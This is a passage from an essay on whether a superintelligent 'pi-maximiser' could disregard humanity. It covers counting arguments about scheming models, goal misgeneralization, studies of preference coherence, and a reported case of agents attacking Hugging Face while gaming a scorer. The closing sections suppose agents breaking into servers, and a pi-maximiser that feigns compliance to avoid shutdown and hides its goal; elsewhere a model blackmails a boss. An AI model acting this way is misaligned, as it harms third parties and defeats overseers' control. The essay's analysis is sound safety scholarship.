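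The result also depends on the formula counting digits as a share of the maximum. Suppose instead that the machine valued human flourishing at a fixed 10^20 digits, more than 300,000 times the current record. Once it could compute 10^60 digits, the Earth's sunlight would be worth 4.5 × 10^50 of them, so the machine would take the sunlight. Thorstad calls a similar possibility "rapid swamping", where an agent can achieve enough of some other goal to outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. He thinks nobody has shown that real AI systems would be misaligned to that degree.

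In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare power-seeking AI systems to states. A state may want power without wanting to destroy every rival, partly because it may give modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The weight in the formula could be much smaller than that and still be enough to keep sunlight reaching the Earth.

Christiano thinks it plausible that real AI systems would have this much kindness. People often care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them. If an AI picked up even a little of that attitude, it might be enough for the AI to spare humanity, since doing so could take very few of its resources.

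Soares doubts that such slight kindness would take a form that was good for us. The formula leaves out this problem because *H* equals 1 only when actual people flourish. A real machine might instead care a little about something close to human flourishing. Humans are very fond of dogs, but have bred some with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. A machine might be fond of us in a similar way and prefer a version of humanity that was quieter or easier to please.

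This disagreement is harder to settle than the arithmetic, because giving more weight to the wrong thing doesn't help. Suppose a machine gave a weight of one in a thousand to the existence of contented human minds, and counted simulated minds as human. That is about two million times the weight needed to save the Earth's sunlight. But the machine could satisfy this concern by simulating a few contented people, and it would then have no reason to leave the gap that lets sunlight reach the real ones.

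## Would anyone build or train such an agent?

Probably nobody would build a pi-maximiser on purpose. Anyone who wants digits of pi can run an existing program such as y-cruncher, and anyone able to build a superintelligence would have more profitable uses for it. Companies are also unlikely to build one by accident, given how they now make AI systems. It is much less clear whether their methods could produce a system that has some other goal and gives humans just as little weight.

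In the 2012 paper, Bostrom calls a superintelligence that values only the decimals of pi "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. A programmer can define the digits of pi in a line of code, but nobody has done the same for human welfare.

### An argument about pi in 2012

Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel debated this claim in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, the research group that later became MIRI, and Goertzel chaired the AI company Novamente. Goertzel accepted that the orthogonality thesis might be true, but asked "who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" and wanted to know which goals a superintelligence was likely to have in practice. He proposed an "interdependency thesis" instead: intelligence and final goals are closely connected in the real world, so some goals are much more likely than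 others at a given level of intelligence.

Both theses could be true, since the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Goertzel thought pi was an unlikely goal because calculating it is fairly simple and doesn't need a superintelligence. He also expected that if somebody did build a superintelligence with this goal and connected it to the real world, it would end up with "some different, less idiotic goal".

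Muehlhauser couldn't see why an intelligent system would decide that its goal was stupid, especially as it would have reason to preserve that goal. He suggested replacing "intelligence" with "optimization power", roughly the ability to steer the world towards whatever one prefers. In his view, a machine with a lot of this power and the goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis would simply be very good at solving it, by whatever means necessary. Goertzel found this description too narrow. He said a dog might think of a human as an "eating and mating power", which is accurate but leaves out most of what people do.

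Muehlhauser's reply works for a machine that already has a fixed goal and plans to achieve it, as a pi-maximiser does by definition. It doesn't answer Goertzel's question, which was how likely anyone is to end up with such a machine. But Goertzel didn't explain how the machine's goal would become less idiotic, and he admitted that his intuitions were much stronger than his arguments. He thought the same was true of Muehlhauser.

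One reader replied under the dialogue that pi was a terrible example for Goertzel's purpose, because people happily spend their lives searching its digits for patterns, proving theorems about them, writing ever shorter programs to generate them and building supercomputers to calculate more. Another reader called this a straw man, since Goertzel had never said that a superintelligence would get bored. The enthusiasts show that pi can occupy a clever mind for a lifetime, but they also care about their families and friends, so they are weak evidence that anything would come to want only pi.

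### What the intelligence would be for

Goertzel is right that the arithmetic doesn't need a superintelligence, but getting the equipment might. The Chudnovsky formula would still work for 10^20 digits, about 320,000 times the current record. But at the efficiency of StorageReview's server, the calculation would take around 3.6 billion kilowatt-hours, about what a 400-megawatt power station produces in a year. If the intermediate results took up as much space per digit as before, it would also need about 500 million terabytes of disk.

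A better mathematician couldn't do much about that. Somebody would have to raise the money, persuade manufacturers to supply the disks and get permission to build the power station, or find a way to take these resources from their owners. Superintelligence would help with these jobs, and it would help more if the machine wanted 10^30 digits and had to invent new industries to store them. So a simple goal can require a very capable mind if the agent pursues it on a large enough scale.

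Bostrom's claim about ease has a different problem. Another commenter under the dialogue doubted that anyone knew how to give a machine a goal about the physical world, because a machine perceives the world only through its sensors. A paperclip maximiser might put one paperclip in a box of mirrors so that its sensors showed many. The pi goal has this difficulty too, because it is about digits in physical memory. A goal about human welfare has the same difficulty and several more, so the objection doesn't refute Bostrom, but it does mean that he was comparing two things that nobody knew how to do.

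### Writing a goal and training one

His comparison also makes the most sense if somebody writes the goal into a program. The goal could then be a separate piece of code, and a programmer could replace pi with the square root of 2 without changing the rest of the machine.

Companies make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude without typing in a final goal at any stage. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes two main stages. A neural network first learns to predict the next word in billions of texts written by people. Training strengthens the connections that produced a prediction if it resembles the actual continuation, and weakens them otherwise. People then judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they like more common. Companies also reward models automatically for completing tasks, such as writing code that passes a test.

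Training on human writing may reverse Bostrom's comparison. People constantly write about what they value, so a model that can continue their writing has learned a great deal about human values. It has seen very little writing by anyone who cares only about pi. It could therefore be easier to train a model to act on something like ordinary human values than to train one devoted to digits of pi. However, acting on those values in familiar situations doesn't prove that the model holds them as terminal goals.

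Someone who tried to train a pi-maximiser might well fail. Suppose they rewarded a model for every correct digit it printed. It could earn the same reward in training with any of these tendencies:

- It prints digits when somebody asks for them.
- It does whatever pleases the person or program marking its work.
- It tries to get the highest possible number on the scoreboard.
- It wants as many digits of pi as possible to exist.

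As long as the model can only print digits, its trainers can't tell these tendencies apart. The differences would appear once it had access to a bank account or a power station, and only the last tendency would make it a pi-maximiser. So Goertzel could be right that the builders' goal wouldn't survive, but the goal that replaced it could be just as idiotic, as the scoreboard shows.

### Counting possible goals

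People who want to train a kind AI face the same difficulty. Some conclude that they will probably fail, because many goals would lead a capable model to behave well in training and only a few of those goals include human welfare. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith made this kind of argument in a report on "schemers", models that behave well in training so that they can pursue something else later, as a pi-maximiser that understood its situation would.

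*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies with an argument of the same form whose conclusion is false. It considers a neural network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that fit all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions give wrong answers to almost every other problem. Counting therefore suggests that the network will be useless on new problems, but such networks do learn to add.

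Researchers have deliberately trained networks to get the training examples right and do no better than chance on anything new, but ordinary training doesn't tend to produce such networks. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible outcomes is no evidence of which one training will produce, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how one picks it:

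- Two random endpoints on the circle: 1/3.
- A random point on a radius, with the chord at right angles to it: 1/2.
- A random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint: 1/4.

"Random" has no definite meaning here until somebody chooses a method, and the same is true of a random goal.

Several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay defended counting, arguing that the addition example counts the wrong things. Training adjusts the settings inside a network, and many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so a count of settings correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. One of the commenters, Steven Byrnes, added that more examples will expose a wrong rule for addition but might never expose a capable planner's goal, because a planner that knew it was in training would give the right answers whatever it wanted. He accepts that counting provides very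 little evidence about systems that can't plan this way.

Another commenter mentioned an experiment in which a program was trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games solved the problem, even though countless stranger rules would also have fitted those games. This suggests that a little variety in training can remove a wrong goal before a system is clever enough to hide it, but it doesn't answer Byrnes, because this program couldn't have deceived anyone on purpose.

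The debate over *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* ended closer to agreement. One critic argued that friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any set of possible goals, unless someone deliberately weights the count towards them. The post's author replied that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences for animals as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet legs are common because natural selection favours them. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks this evidence is weaker the less the counting method resembles how people actually train AI systems.

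That seems about right, but if a goal is unlikely because it is one among an enormous number, then wanting only digits of pi is very unlikely too. Giving more weight to simple goals would make pi more likely, but also the square root of 2 and every other number with a short formula. At most, counting possible goals supports the claim that a trained superintelligence would want something that leaves humans out, and pi is only an example of such a goal.

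### Would a trained model have one goal at all?

Belrose and Pope question an assumption that both sides of this argument can make, which is that the model has a goal. They doubt that training will produce a machine with a separate "goal slot" that could hold pi as easily as anything else. Keeping every ability ready for any possible goal is inefficient, and training tends to favour skills that suit the tasks at hand. They think a model is more likely to learn many habits for different situations, which people may or may not describe as a goal.

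Even a system with an explicit score might not pursue it in the way one would expect. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for operations and chooses the one that a classifier rates as least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that with more plans to choose from, it would find ones that fooled the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating on anyone, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers. This is convincing for a classifier that has learned only what past plans looked like. But a pi-maximiser would have to predict what each plan would cause, and better predictions would make it harder to fool.

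Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs trained by methods like today's to have preferences very different from ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they offer no theory that data could refute. Heylighen goes further and argues that language models hardly pose this danger, because they learn human values along with human knowledge. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly call it wrong, since that is what people write. He thinks there is zero probability that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible would propose human flesh as a raw material.

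The chance that someone would build or train such an agent is above zero. Crime novels and court reports are full of plans for murder and theft, though Heylighen considers it highly unlikely that the training texts contain any. He accepts that a model trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the boss, and that companies need to train models not to do this. So a model can know what people approve of and still do something they would condemn.

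Another of Heylighen's arguments would apply to a pi-maximiser however it was built. A chess player with 30 possible moves a turn for 60 turns faces about 4 × 10^88 sequences of moves, and the real world offers far more possibilities. He thinks living things cope because they have many values, such as fear and hunger, that direct their attention to what matters. A machine with one overriding goal would lack this guidance. If it tried to list every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, sunspots and so on without end.

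Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, because winning is the only goal of chess programs, and they have beaten the best human players for decades. They estimate which positions are promising and concentrate on those instead of examining 10^88 sequences. Heylighen replies that shortcuts of this kind depend on the particular problem. But a pi-maximiser's instrumental goals could direct its attention across many problems. It would monitor the supply of chips because it needs chips, and it would ignore termites unless they were eating something it used. It would be dangerous if its plan were better than its opponents' plans, even if it weren't the best possible one.

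His practical objection is stronger. If a company forced a model to judge everything by a single measure, the model would be less flexible and would probably look for loopholes in the measure, so customers would have little reason to buy the model.

### How consistent are today's models?

A pi-maximiser's preferences would be consistent, because it would always choose the outcome with more expected digits. It could never prefer outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A. Researchers have tested whether language models have similarly consistent preferences.

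Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes. Circular preferences became much rarer as models got larger, with a probability below 1% in the largest. A single utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop coherent values as they grow.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices doesn't show whether the same values would carry over to new ones. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier experiment and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. For a pi-maximiser, the versions might range from a thousand digits to a billion. Each model then chose between every version and each of 30 other outcomes 20 times, making about 420,000 choices.

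If a model really values what changes along the ladder, it should choose a better version over the same alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one. On average, the models passed this test for only 59.5% of the series. Yet they could usually tell which version was better, choosing it about 97% of the time when they compared two versions from the same ladder directly.

Larger models weren't always more consistent. The results for the six models tested both with and without time to reason before answering were as follows:

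| Model | Series passed without reasoning | Series passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (OpenAI) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest one in both conditions, which suggests that consistency doesn't simply grow with size. A version of GLM-4.5 that had only learned to predict text passed 10.1% of the series. Later training might make preferences much more consistent, but Ajayi and colleagues measured this version's choices by a different method, so the comparison is uncertain.

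The test is strict because a model must get all six steps in a series right to pass it. A model with an independent 92% chance of getting each step right would pass only about 60% of the series. But a model that always chose the ladder's outcome, however bad the version, would also pass, because its success rate would never fall. Opus 4.6 may have benefited from this, as its average success rate hardly changed along the ladder.

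Together, the two experiments suggest that models do tend to prefer some outcomes over others, but not with the exact ranking that a single terminal goal would produce. Models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, on which the people who wrote their training texts disagree, and most consistent about life and the survival of species. But a more consistent model isn't necessarily more like a pi-maximiser, since it could consistently put human welfare first.

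### Pursuing a task and wanting it

The preferences a model reports in a questionnaire may matter less than how it behaves when it has a task and the means to carry it out. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to work out how an automated scorer would mark their assigned task. An agent can pursue a task this single-mindedly without having any goal that lasts beyond the task.

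Suppose a user tells two agents on Monday to compute as many digits of pi as they can by Friday. One is a pi-maximiser, and the other does whatever its current task requires. Both might break into someone else's servers on Tuesday to compute more digits. If the user cancels the task on Wednesday and asks for a poem, the second agent writes the poem and has no further interest in pi. The pi-maximiser may also write one if refusing would get it switched off, but it will look for a way to resume computing pi.

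Breaking into the servers therefore doesn't show that an agent has a terminal goal. A better test would be to watch the agent on many unrelated tasks and see whether it keeps steering them towards the same end, though a clever pi-maximiser would try to hide this.

People could face a temporary version of this problem even if nobody built or trained a pi-maximiser. If a very capable agent pursued every task without limit, one user could cause the problem by asking for as many digits of pi as possible and forgetting to mention a deadline. The owners of the servers would suffer the same break-in from either agent, but people could stop the one following a user's request by changing its instructions, if they noticed in time and it didn't treat their interference as another obstacle to the task.
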